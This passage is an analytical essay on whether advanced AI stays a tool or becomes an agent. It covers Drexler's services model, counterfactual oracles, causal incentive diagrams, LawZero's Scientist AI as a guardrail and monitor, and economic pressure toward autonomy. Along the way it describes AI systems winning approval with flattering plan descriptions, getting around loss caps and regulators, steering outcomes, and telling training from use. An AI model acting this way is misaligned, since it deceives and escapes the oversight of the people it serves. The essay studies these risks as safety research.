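How well this answers Karnofsky depends on how the tool ranks plans. Suppose the trading firm's tool has found two. One would earn $5 million if adopted, but its plain description gives it only a 40 per cent chance of the manager's approval. The other would earn $3 million and has a flattering description that gives it a 90 per cent chance. A tool that ranks plans by their profit if adopted puts the $5 million plan first. If the ranking also accounts for how likely the manager is to approve each plan after reading its description, the $3 million plan comes first, because its expected profit is $2.7 million and the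 other's is $2 million.

The tool in Karnofsky's sketch scores actions, not its reports about them, so a flattering report would not raise a score. But a firm could easily lose this property by training the tool on how much money the firm made after each recommendation. Armstrong's disguised plan is a harder case. People would stop the honest version of the plan halfway, so the disguised version ranks higher even if the ranking assumes that people adopt whichever plan is recommended, unless the plans are short or the manager reviews each stage.

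Yudkowsky's reply shows that displaying a plan protects people only as far as they can judge it, though it does not show that a tool must turn into an agent. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake. The firm's manager can see what is wrong with buying a supplier to cut its output, but probably not why one sequence of a thousand small orders makes more money than another.

### Drexler's many services

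Karnofsky's proposal still includes one planner that can plan anything. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that nobody needs to build even that. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of AI services that each do one kind of task, such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a design for errors. One service would develop new services, so the whole collection could produce a system for any new task and would be as general as any single agent. Some services would be agents, such as the driver of a car, but Drexler said in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that agents "are not central, they are products".

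Drexler's favourite example is translation. An excellent translator has to know about history, sport, chemistry and human motives, yet the task is finished once the text is translated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would give an intelligent system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this applies to goals with no limits in scope or time, and that practical tasks are nearly always limited in both. A translation system that spent effort on acquiring computers would be worse at translating. He concludes that training for speed and quality removes such behaviour and leaves the resulting components no spare time to think about world domination.

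Large projects would work much as they do in human organisations. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent synthesis from Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, competing models propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry out its parts with fixed authority and budgets, and monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. In the trading firm, one service might forecast prices, another propose trades and a third check for legal problems. A fourth would place the approved orders, spending at most $1 million and stopping at four o'clock. Drexler expects that systems with different training and information and opposing jobs would struggle to collude, since one honest critic could expose the rest.

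Drexler thinks developers have commercial reasons to build AI as a set of specialized services. Customers pay for particular services, and none of these needs every ability. Developers can test parts separately, reuse those that work, and pool what they learn, as a self-driving car maker does when it trains one system on data from its whole fleet. A self-improving general agent would need all the same functions and would also have to do the work of a development laboratory. It would be harder to build and riskier to use, and Drexler cannot find a service that only it could provide.

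Drexler concedes more about speed than Karnofsky did. He expects firms to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI systems, such as those in financial trading. Strategic decisions allow more time and carry higher stakes, and a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer people several excellent options. If he is right, programs will execute a firm's trades, while people will still decide which markets to enter, how much to risk and whether to buy a supplier. His view would be less plausible if owners began to hand over those decisions too, with no budget or time limit, and outperformed the owners who did not.

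Making money is a harder case than translation because it has no natural end point. The firm can give every trade a budget and a deadline and still reinvest the proceeds, so that thousands of limited tasks serve an unlimited aim. Drexler recognises something similar in the economy as a whole, which tends towards self-preservation and resource acquisition. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. Critch declines to call the production web an agent for a similar reason, but in his scenario it still uses up the oxygen.

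Drexler also warns against giving a system driven by reinforcement learning full access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a company's share price falling and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He calls the example "unpleasantly realistic". So he shares the fear behind the other views, and claims only that people could have the benefits of AI without taking this risk. He also thinks that general agents will probably appear unless someone prevents it, because so many people want to build them.

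Drexler's recent writing is more confident about the direction of AI development. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, traces the expectation that AI will have drives to our experience of minds that evolved. In evolution, survival comes first, but developers select AI models for how well they do tasks. In the later synthesis, he admits that the title "drops important qualifiers", since models can learn goal-directed behaviour from their data and training. He also maintains that developers have moved towards his approach by combining several components into larger systems and using so-called agents mainly to organise limited tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that the first powerful AI would be a collection of services rather than one independent agent.

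One commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* could not see how calling intelligence a resource leads to the conclusion that structured workflows can replace agents. The record since 2019 is more mixed than Drexler's summary of it. Businesses mostly buy help with limited tasks, but they often get it from one general-purpose model with different instructions for each job, as Pomerantz's trading program does. The proposer, the critic and the monitor may then be copies of the same model, and Drexler lists similarity among systems as a condition that makes collusion easier.

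### Whether consistency implies goals

Some people argue on mathematical grounds that a capable system cannot remain a tool. Suppose a program will pay up to 60 cents for a contract worth $1 if a share rises, and up to 50 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. A rival can sell it both for $1.10, pay out $1 whatever happens, and keep 10 cents. A competent system should avoid such losses, so we should expect its choices to be consistent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet four conditions of consistency acts as though maximising expected utility. It seems to follow that a capable enough system will pursue a goal, with the dangers that brings.

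Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that it does not follow, because the theorem does not restrict what the utility can depend on. Any system, even one that only twitches, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the system does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to all other histories. Karnofsky had made much the same point in passing in his 2012 essay, noting that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, "as to any set of actions". Drexler also points out that trivial agents can easily satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

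The firm can fix its program by making the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The rival's trick then stops working, but the predictor is still indifferent to whether the share rises. The conclusion that it will seek money requires the further premise that its utility depends on money. That premise does not follow from the theorem, though training the predictor on profit might make it true.

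Shah's argument therefore supports only one prediction about the firm, that greater accuracy and consistency will not be enough to make its predictor seek wealth. The argument would seem less important if systems trained only to be accurate and consistent began to gather resources in unrelated settings. It does not weaken the arguments from competition and training. People also still dispute whether it helps to talk about what AI wants, and Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

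### Slow adoption and outside control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect people to stay in charge, but their reasons concern organisations more than software design. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping its control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

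Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI progresses in stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, and a better model removes few of them. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They argue that both harms and benefits arrive when someone deploys a system, so managers and regulators get many chances to intervene. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and they think this control is possible without alignment, which means giving a system aims that match people's own.

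A trading firm already works under controls of this kind. Its broker limits how much it can borrow, its risk department caps its daily losses, and the exchange can halt trading. These limits lie outside the predictor, so better forecasts don't remove them.

Firms also need reliability, which is different from average ability. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any error spoils the result, it will complete a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. Average accuracy can also conceal the cost of rare errors. A program that earns $1,000 on each of 999 trades and loses $2 million on the next is right 99.9 per cent of the time but has lost about $1 million. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards Science AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor helped write a paper proposing that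 developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

On this view, the firm will use its predictor for advice at first and slowly give it more authority, within limits that people continue to control. The profits may also be modest if, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, AI will not forecast events such as elections much better than trained people do.

The speed of adoption varies widely between industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match doctors' diagnoses in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Trading looks more like coding, because the work is digital, results arrive quickly, and programs already place many of the orders. The argument from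 slow adoption is therefore probably weaker for trading than for almost any other industry.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. The point about control matters more for a program that plans. A cap on daily losses works well against a program that takes no account of it, but one that picks the most profitable action may get around the cap, for instance by opening a second account, just as it would get around a regulator who blocked the purchase of the supplier.

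Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is difficult to test. They concede in the guide that many readers find it almost tautological, and they offer it as a prescription as well as a prediction. They say that agents able to transform real industries would challenge their claims about external barriers much more seriously. In 2026 they acknowledged in their newsletter that there was growing evidence that agents could work almost unaided for very long periods on certain tasks. This is consistent with their thesis, because they always expected AI systems' abilities to improve faster than people adopted them. It would count against the thesis if firms gave such agents control of large sums soon after release, and neither losses nor regulators made the firms stop.

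### How Karnofsky's forecast has fared

In 2023, participants in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* compared Karnofsky's forecast with Gwern's opposite one. One participant credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI systems, which produce text and images on request, but thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Since then, language models have moved much further from predicting text to acting.

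Another participant pointed out something that had surprised both camps. Soares had once used the task of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to give a machine a sensible goal, since a maximiser that took the goal literally might flood the room. A robot built on a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, and stop if someone asked. This is somewhat reassuring about agents, but it does not support the forecast that people would prefer tools.

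Karnofsky predicted the technology more accurately than he predicted how people would use it. A language model with no connection to the outside world only produces text, and even Soares agrees, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, that such models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold tries to supply them. As Karnofsky expected, calculation can still be separated from execution. But scaffolds much like Tallinn's "master" program are now common products, and Pomerantz's tutorial explains how to write one that trades.

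## The view that predictors can be kept free of goals by design

Other researchers think developers can build a predictor with no goals of its own if they control what its training rewards. They accept that firms are under pressure to build agents and that careless training can teach a predictor to steer events. But a predictor can improve its score by influencing the world only if the score depends on something its answers can change, and most of their designs try to remove that dependence.

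### Answers that nobody reads

The simplest such design is the counterfactual oracle, which *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes as choosing each answer as if it expected nobody to read it. Suppose a newspaper asks such an oracle every morning for the chance of a run on a bank.

1. The oracle produces a forecast. Nothing in its input shows whether anyone will read it.
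2. A random number generator hides the forecast with a probability of, say, 1 per cent.
3. On a hidden day, nobody sees the forecast. Software waits to find out whether a run happens, scores the forecast and uses the score in training.
4. On every other day, the newspaper publishes the forecast, and training ignores it.

Suppose the chance of a run is 30 per cent when nobody reads a forecast. Under squared error, a forecast of p has an expected error of (p − 0.3)² + 0.21 on a hidden day and is not scored on any other day. In the earlier bank example, announcing a run could shrink the second term, but here depositors never see the forecasts that are scored. A forecast of 98 per cent would raise the expected error from 0.21 to 0.67, so the oracle does best by forecasting 30 per cent.

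The design is wasteful because only one answer in a hundred can be used for training. A trading firm that made one forecast on each of about 250 trading days a year would collect two or three usable answers a year and need four centuries to collect a thousand. A firm that forecast 10,000 prices a day would collect a hundred usable answers a day, which is more practical, but it could not trade on those hundred forecasts.

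The answers also describe a world in which nobody read them. This helps with warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks about future risks wants predictions they can use to prevent the predicted outcome. If an oracle gives a bridge a 40 per cent chance of failing and the council then repairs it, a grader who watched the real bridge would count a useful warning as a mistake. A counterfactual oracle avoids this penalty because its forecast is for the world in which nobody read the warning. For the trading firm, however, the forecast is less useful because it leaves out the effect of the firm's own order, and this problem grows with the firm.

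*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's model of the world. The user receives every answer, but the answers are only as good as the model's prediction of what would have happened if nobody had read them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits how much information each answer can carry. An oracle that can reply only "buy", "sell" or "hold" has little room to manipulate its reader. However, those replies are enough for a trading program to spend money, and neither design prevents a customer from connecting the oracle to such a program.

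### How a diagram can show an incentive

Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a way to check a system for incentives before anyone builds it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) defines diagrams with different kinds of nodes for decisions, chance events and utility, and arrows from causes to effects.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these drawings to define an instrumental control incentive, which a system has over a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. If no path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility, the incentive cannot exist, whatever the numbers are. If there is such a path, the incentive exists for at least some numbers that fit the drawing.

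For the trading firm's predictor, the decision is which forecast to output, and the variable to check is the market price.

| What the training rewards | Route from forecast to reward | Could the predictor gain by controlling the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old records | Forecast → score | No |
| Accuracy on live prices | Forecast → trade → price → score | Possibly |
| Profit | Forecast → trade → price → profit | Possibly |
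| Accuracy on hidden forecasts only | Forecast → score | No |

In the first row, the score depends on a recorded price, which no forecast can change. The last row is the counterfactual oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws it as two copies of the world: the real one, where people read the answer, and a second one, where nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

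The method depends on drawing every arrow that matters. Suppose the firm trains on old records, as in the first row, but its managers keep whichever version earned the most last quarter. That adds a causal path from the forecast, through the price, to the managers' choice of version, even though the training code hasn't changed.

The diagram also changes if the firm makes the decision. In all four rows, the firm chooses trades, trades move prices, and prices determine profit. Removing the predictor's incentive to control the price leaves the firm's incentive in place, which is the economic objection to every design of this kind.

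### Short horizons

Developers can also remove a route to goals by limiting how far into the future an answer's effects count toward the reward. The counterfactual oracle already depends on this. A forecast published on Monday may affect how depositors behave on Tuesday, when that day's forecast happens to be hidden. If developers graded a week's answers together, the oracle would be rewarded for a Monday forecast that made depositors more predictable, because its Tuesday forecast would score better. Developers must therefore grade each answer separately and give no credit for its later effects.

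Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proved a theorem about a system of this kind in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. It maximises only the reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent might persuade the operator to do something outside, but the episode would end before the operator could do it, so the agent would gain no reward from it.

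The agent has to learn this from experience, and it could learn something else. Its past rewards could be explained as equal to whatever the operator types, or to whatever a certain part of the computer's memory ends up containing, even if someone alters it after the episode. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but the second would give the agent a reason to get someone to alter the memory. Cohen and his colleagues make the agent favour explanations that need less memory to compute, and assume that explanations involving the outside world need more. They then prove that the agent eventually has no incentive to seek power outside the room.

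The proof shows only that the agent eventually becomes unambitious, so it might be ambitious at first. The proof also assumes that the room is sealed and that the agent considers a correct explanation among its candidates. The agent is an idealisation that would need far more computing power than anyone has. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that every sufficiently intelligent agent must seek power, whatever its goal.

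The trading firm could not put its whole business in the sealed room, because its profits come from outside. It could have an operator reward investment advice for how good it looked within the hour, but that would favour advice that sounds good. The owner could also leave the room and trade on the advice, as the buyer of an oracle could.

A more practical version would train a trading program on each day's profit alone. This would discourage it from buying the supplier, but would not prevent manipulation that brings an immediate profit, such as Coscia's fake orders. Krueger and colleagues also found that some learners designed to ignore future rewards still behaved as though they were pursuing them, so developers would need to test whether the restriction had worked.

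### Scientist AI

Cohen later worked with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on a much more ambitious design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed combining a world model, which generates theories that might explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions and has no lasting goals.

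In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's overview, now calls the two parts a generator and an estimator. If the trading firm asks whether a manufacturer will miss its sales target, the generator might suggest that the manufacturer's largest customer is about to leave. If the estimator gives this a 30 per cent chance, and puts the chance of a miss at 80 per cent if the customer leaves and 10 per cent otherwise, the answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 per cent. The generator can be biased or even misleading as long as the estimator is neutral, because the estimator evaluates each suggestion before it affects the answer.

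Fornasiere and colleagues see two ways an estimator could lose its neutrality. The first is through its data. People write to persuade, sell and defend themselves, and a system that learns to continue their text may learn to do the same. LawZero therefore plans to attach a source to each claim. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a particular person wrote those words on a particular date, and the system would have to infer whether the claim was true. It would treat a chief executive's optimistic forecast of next year's sales the same way. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would tend to repeat them, while Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people making them.

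The second is through training that rewards the effects of answers. LawZero's rule against this, which it calls consequence invariance, excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also forbids choosing between saved versions of the system based on their error after release, which would be the kind of outer loop Krueger and colleagues tested. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

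The estimator still has to answer questions about events that its forecasts influence. Fornasiere and colleagues borrow a solution from work on oracles and ask how probable an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, regardless of the answer it would actually give. In the bank example, the estimator would fill in the earlier table but would not choose which forecast to publish. They admit that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

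If the predictor doesn't choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts, its scaffold must, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out. LawZero's main technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires the scaffold to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that would mean publishing the forecast of a 20 per cent chance of a run. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a more neutral option, publishing the forecast that commits least about the future. Of the bank's three self-fulfilling forecasts, that is presumably 60 per cent, which would leave the bank with a 60 per cent chance of a run. A rule that ignores consequences can therefore lead to harm, and a safer rule requires someone to decide which outcomes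 are bad.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Even if training never rewards influence, it could produce a predictor with a hidden aim by accident. Such a predictor might report that harmful actions were safe. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is very unlikely. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit, despite a guardrail that withholds answers it judges too risky. Their theorem says that at every step of training,

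probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

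The proof takes a few lines, so the main question is whether R and C are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 crucial messages to each. To let this harm through, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages in the same direction. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

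Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the errors could easily be related. A predictor with one false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might misjudge most of the 10,000 messages, and R could then be closer to one in a hundred. They acknowledge that their estimate can break down if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect training error. For a single false belief like this, though, I think their argument needs much stronger support than the example provides.

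The case for a small C is that training gets no signal from the consequences of answers, so nothing pushes it towards the dangerous predictors. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training errors, but failing to find any would not prove it.

Consequence invariance also permits some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that the forecasts influence. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. The rule therefore stops this predictor from favouring one direction, but the predictor could still keep the number near zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

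The predictor might also fail to recognise a hazard that its data barely mention, or leave out some of what it has learned. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, so people can trust it when it is confident. This is enough for a guardrail only if the guardrail treats uncertainty as a reason to stop. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in both theory and practice, and that even a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agents.

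Evidence from a working system could settle some of this, but there was none by late 2026. The technical paper specifies what the step that attaches sources to claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In experiments published by LawZero, existing language models could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity and could learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers use one kind mainly in training, so a model might be able to tell training from use and behave differently in each. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the project. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

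### Asking a predictor for text

People can try a version of this approach with existing language models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider how to do this safely with a model that has learned only to predict text. The user supplies text as evidence about the situation, and the model predicts what comes next. Someone who wants help with AI safety might supply the title page of a paper by a respected researcher. If the model predicts what the researcher would write, the result should be about as safe as the researcher's own work.

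But the model might predict a different author. Suppose it gives a 0.1 per cent chance that a paper of this kind comes from a highly intelligent AI that is hostile to people. Suppose also that one in 100 human papers is good, compared with one in ten of the AI's. Asking for a good paper raises the chance that the predicted author is the AI to about 1 per cent. Now suppose the user asks for a brilliant paper instead, and that only one in 100,000 human papers is brilliant, but still one in ten of the AI's. The chance rises to 91 per cent. The model would then be predicting what a hostile AI would write, and the user might follow the paper's advice, even though the model itself has no hostile goal.

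*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that asking a predictor for more means asking about something less likely, which adds to this risk. Users can reduce it by requesting modest improvements, or text from a date before such an AI could have existed. Asking the model to assume that something good has happened also helps, but mainly when the model assigns a probability well below 50 per cent to a hostile superintelligence already existing. As AI systems write more of the world's text, it becomes harder to describe a document that only a person could have written.

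A trading firm would be tempted to ask a predictive model for the diary of an investor who turned $1,000 into $1 billion in two years. This is the wrong kind of request because the most likely author of such a diary might be a fraudster or an AI agent. A program that carried out each day's entry would be pursuing that author's plan, even though the model was only predicting text.

Scientist AI is meant to estimate whether a claim is true instead of predicting what someone would write. That protects a firm using it from output that imitates a hostile author, but the firm can still ask which trade will make the most money and have a program place it.

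### Using a predictor to check agents

Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents from their predictor, and say that their safety argument does not cover those agents. A neutral predictor might even make such an agent more effective, because the agent would plan using better forecasts.

Their main answer is to use the predictor to check agents that others will build anyway. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. Before anyone installs the patch, the predictor estimates its effects, and separate controls verify the result. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents Scientist AI as a monitor that could block harmful actions by the most advanced AI systems.

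The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the agent acts with the odds if it does not. If an action raised the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, it would roughly double the odds, and a guardrail that allowed at most a 1.5-fold increase would block it. An action that multiplied the odds by only 1.2 would pass. But ten such actions could together multiply them by about six, so Bengio and colleagues suggest also limiting the system's total risk.

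Using a predictor to check an agent's plans fits the economic pressure to deploy agents better than doing without agents does. If the automatic check takes a second, a firm can keep most of the speed it would gain by removing a human manager, except in the fastest trading. But a predictor much weaker than the agent might miss flaws in the agent's plan. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. A firm might buy one to avoid fines or faulty trades, as it buys other risk controls.

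A firm has much less reason to buy protection against itself. Bengio and colleagues leave the designer to specify which harm the guardrail should prevent. One of their examples is a concentration of economic resources in a single actor beyond some threshold. A trading firm is unlikely to specify its own growth as the harm, and if it has its own copy of the system, it can raise the threshold or remove the guardrail.

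These designs could give an owner forecasts undistorted by any hidden aim. If the firm asked whether buying the supplier would ruin a rival, the predictor should answer honestly, but the firm could still go ahead with the purchase, or avoid asking at all. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want to restrict and regulate access to Scientist AI. A developer could keep the predictor on its own servers and refuse certain requests, or an exchange could require an independent check on large orders. Either arrangement would constrain the owner only if the developer or exchange kept control of it and the owner could not get a comparable predictor elsewhere.

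## How strong is the economic pull towards autonomy?

Owners are more likely to accept limits on a system's autonomy if the limits cost them little. If a program that trades on its own earns 1 per cent more than one whose trades a manager must approve, a cautious owner may still require approval. If it earns ten times as much, few owners will, and competitors may drive those few out of business.

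People who expect competition to replace tools with agents predict a large gap that grows as programs get faster. If they are right, businesses where speed is profitable should stop requiring approval first, and most others should follow later. People who expect powerful AI to remain a set of tools predict that firms will delegate quick, limited tasks to programs but keep large commitments for themselves, even once programs could handle those too.

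The other views depend less on how strong the pull is. A few owners who let programs trade and reinvest unsupervised could be enough to produce an arrangement that acts as an agent. A predictor can come to steer events without any agents, and designers of goal-free predictors mostly assume the pull exists.

### What a whole economy might gain

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much a whole economy would gain from autonomy by simulating two economies from 2025 to 2045. In the tool economy, AI only helps people do research. In the agent economy, AI also does research and ordinary work by itself, and firms can add AI workers by buying more computing hardware.

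Both versions use a standard formula,

output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

where K is the stock of physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the amount of labour. In the tool economy, L counts only people, whose numbers grow by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year. In the agent economy it also counts agents, each of which does the work of between one and ten people. If K and A stay the same, doubling L raises output by 57 per cent. Research raises A. Tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive, while each agent researcher is worth between one and 20 people. Sytsma drew these and other uncertain values at random from wide ranges and ran the model 1,000 times.

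On average, the economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year without AI, 2.0 per cent with tools and 5.8 per cent with agents. The agent economy therefore grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the tool economy on average, and by 2045 it was on average about 3.6 times as large. A few runs with explosive growth raise these averages. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points a year, enough to make an economy about two-thirds larger after 20 years.

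Much of the agent economy's lead follows from the definitions. Sytsma calls it "unsurprising", because the tool economy depends on the number of people and the agent economy does not. The model also gives tools no direct effect on ordinary work, so an accountant with an excellent AI tool produces no more than before until researchers improve technology in general. Yet Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity in a range of jobs by 14 to 60 per cent. If tools made every worker 30 per cent more productive, the model's formula would give 19 per cent more output, whereas tools add only 3 per cent by 2045 in the simulations.

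Sytsma makes the generous assumptions that each agent is at least as productive as an average worker, can replace a person completely and works safely, and that the economy adapts without unemployment or unrest. Sytsma acknowledges that existing systems may be less productive than people and that studies of current AI suggest it complements human labour. If agents still needed people for part of the work, a shortage of people would hold back the agent economy too.

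Even so, the tool economy grew faster than the agent economy in about 2 per cent of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce. This may be possible only because the agent economy's research equation leaves out the boost that tools give to human researchers.

Where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth improved only slightly, but where they made up more than 90 per cent, the lead in growth exceeded 15 percentage points a year by 2045. A society that added only a few agents would therefore see almost none of the promised gain, and would have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to add more.

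The simulation has no competing firms, but firms would decide whether to dismiss the manager, and their incentives can be stronger or weaker than society's. A high-frequency trader profits from reaching an order 100 microseconds before a rival, though the economy gains almost nothing. A hospital might refuse an agent that would help patients on average, because one lawsuit could ruin it. Sytsma calculates that staying with tools until 2045 would be worthwhile if the safety and other benefits were worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP. A government might accept that cost to avoid a catastrophe, but a single firm would bear the cost of its own caution and receive very little of the benefit.

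### YouTube's change of recommender

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites YouTube as a company that replaced a predictor with an agent because the agent was worth more.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the earlier system, which used one neural network to pick candidate videos and another to rank them. Sodhani explains, in notes with the same title, that the first network learned to predict which video a user would watch at a given time. YouTube was already using live A/B tests to choose between versions, so the system had an outer loop that could reward influence on viewers. According to *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019), the company had switched its target from views to watch time in 2012.

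*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the replacement for one of the networks that picked candidates. The replacement treats each recommendation as an action and learns by reinforcement. A recommendation earns nothing if the user ignores the video, but if the user watches it, the reward includes that viewing and what the user does over the next four to ten hours.

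The difference matters when the most likely choice is not the most valuable one. Suppose a viewer has a 50 per cent chance of watching a familiar ten-minute clip and then leaving, and a 30 per cent chance of starting an unfamiliar series and staying for an hour. A system that predicts the next video will rank the clip first, but one trained to increase later viewing will rank the series first, because it brings an average of 18 minutes of viewing compared with five for the clip.

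The new system had to learn mostly from records of what older systems had recommended, so it could repeat their biases. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with ten imaginary items worth from 1 to 10 points and an old system that showed the worst ones most often. By their formula, a learner that did not correct for this bias would choose the best item only 4.5 per cent of the time and each of the two middle items 13.6 per cent. Giving more weight to results from rarely shown items led the learner to choose the best one. On YouTube, the same correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the most heavily recommended videos.

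The measured gains were small. Adding some random exploration raised viewing time by 0.07 per cent. The correction for old habits had no clear effect on viewing time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 per cent. Adapting the method to recommend several videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains cannot be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test. All the tests also compared one form of reinforcement learning with another, so none measures what YouTube gained by giving up the older predictor.

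In a 2019 talk reported by the New York Times, Minmin Chen gave a more relevant figure: the new system had raised views across YouTube by nearly 1 per cent. Chen called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years. A YouTube spokesman disputed that ranking and said the system was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing bias towards popular videos. The tripling of less-recommended videos supports that account of its purpose, although the system was rewarded for viewing, not accuracy.

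For a site with two billion users, even a 1 per cent gain is worth a great deal of advertising revenue, so a large company may change how it trains a system for a gain that a small one would hardly notice. But YouTube was an easy case because its recommendations already went straight to viewers, so the company did not have to remove anyone's approval or take on an obvious new legal risk. The case shows that a firm will train for consequences when that pays slightly better than training for prediction, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a bank would let a system trained this way move money.

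In the same talk, Chen said of the new system, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The New York Times profiled Caleb Cain, who spent years watching far-right videos that YouTube recommended. But Cain's political change was complete by November 2016, probably before YouTube introduced reinforcement learning, and later recommendations helped reverse the change.

Larger studies have found modest political effects. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi et al. (2024) concluded that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, recommendations have played "if anything, a moderating role" in partisan viewing. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the bot's old preference within about 30 videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble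 recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people and found that deliberately slanted recommendations had limited effects on their views. Exposure averaged only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania.

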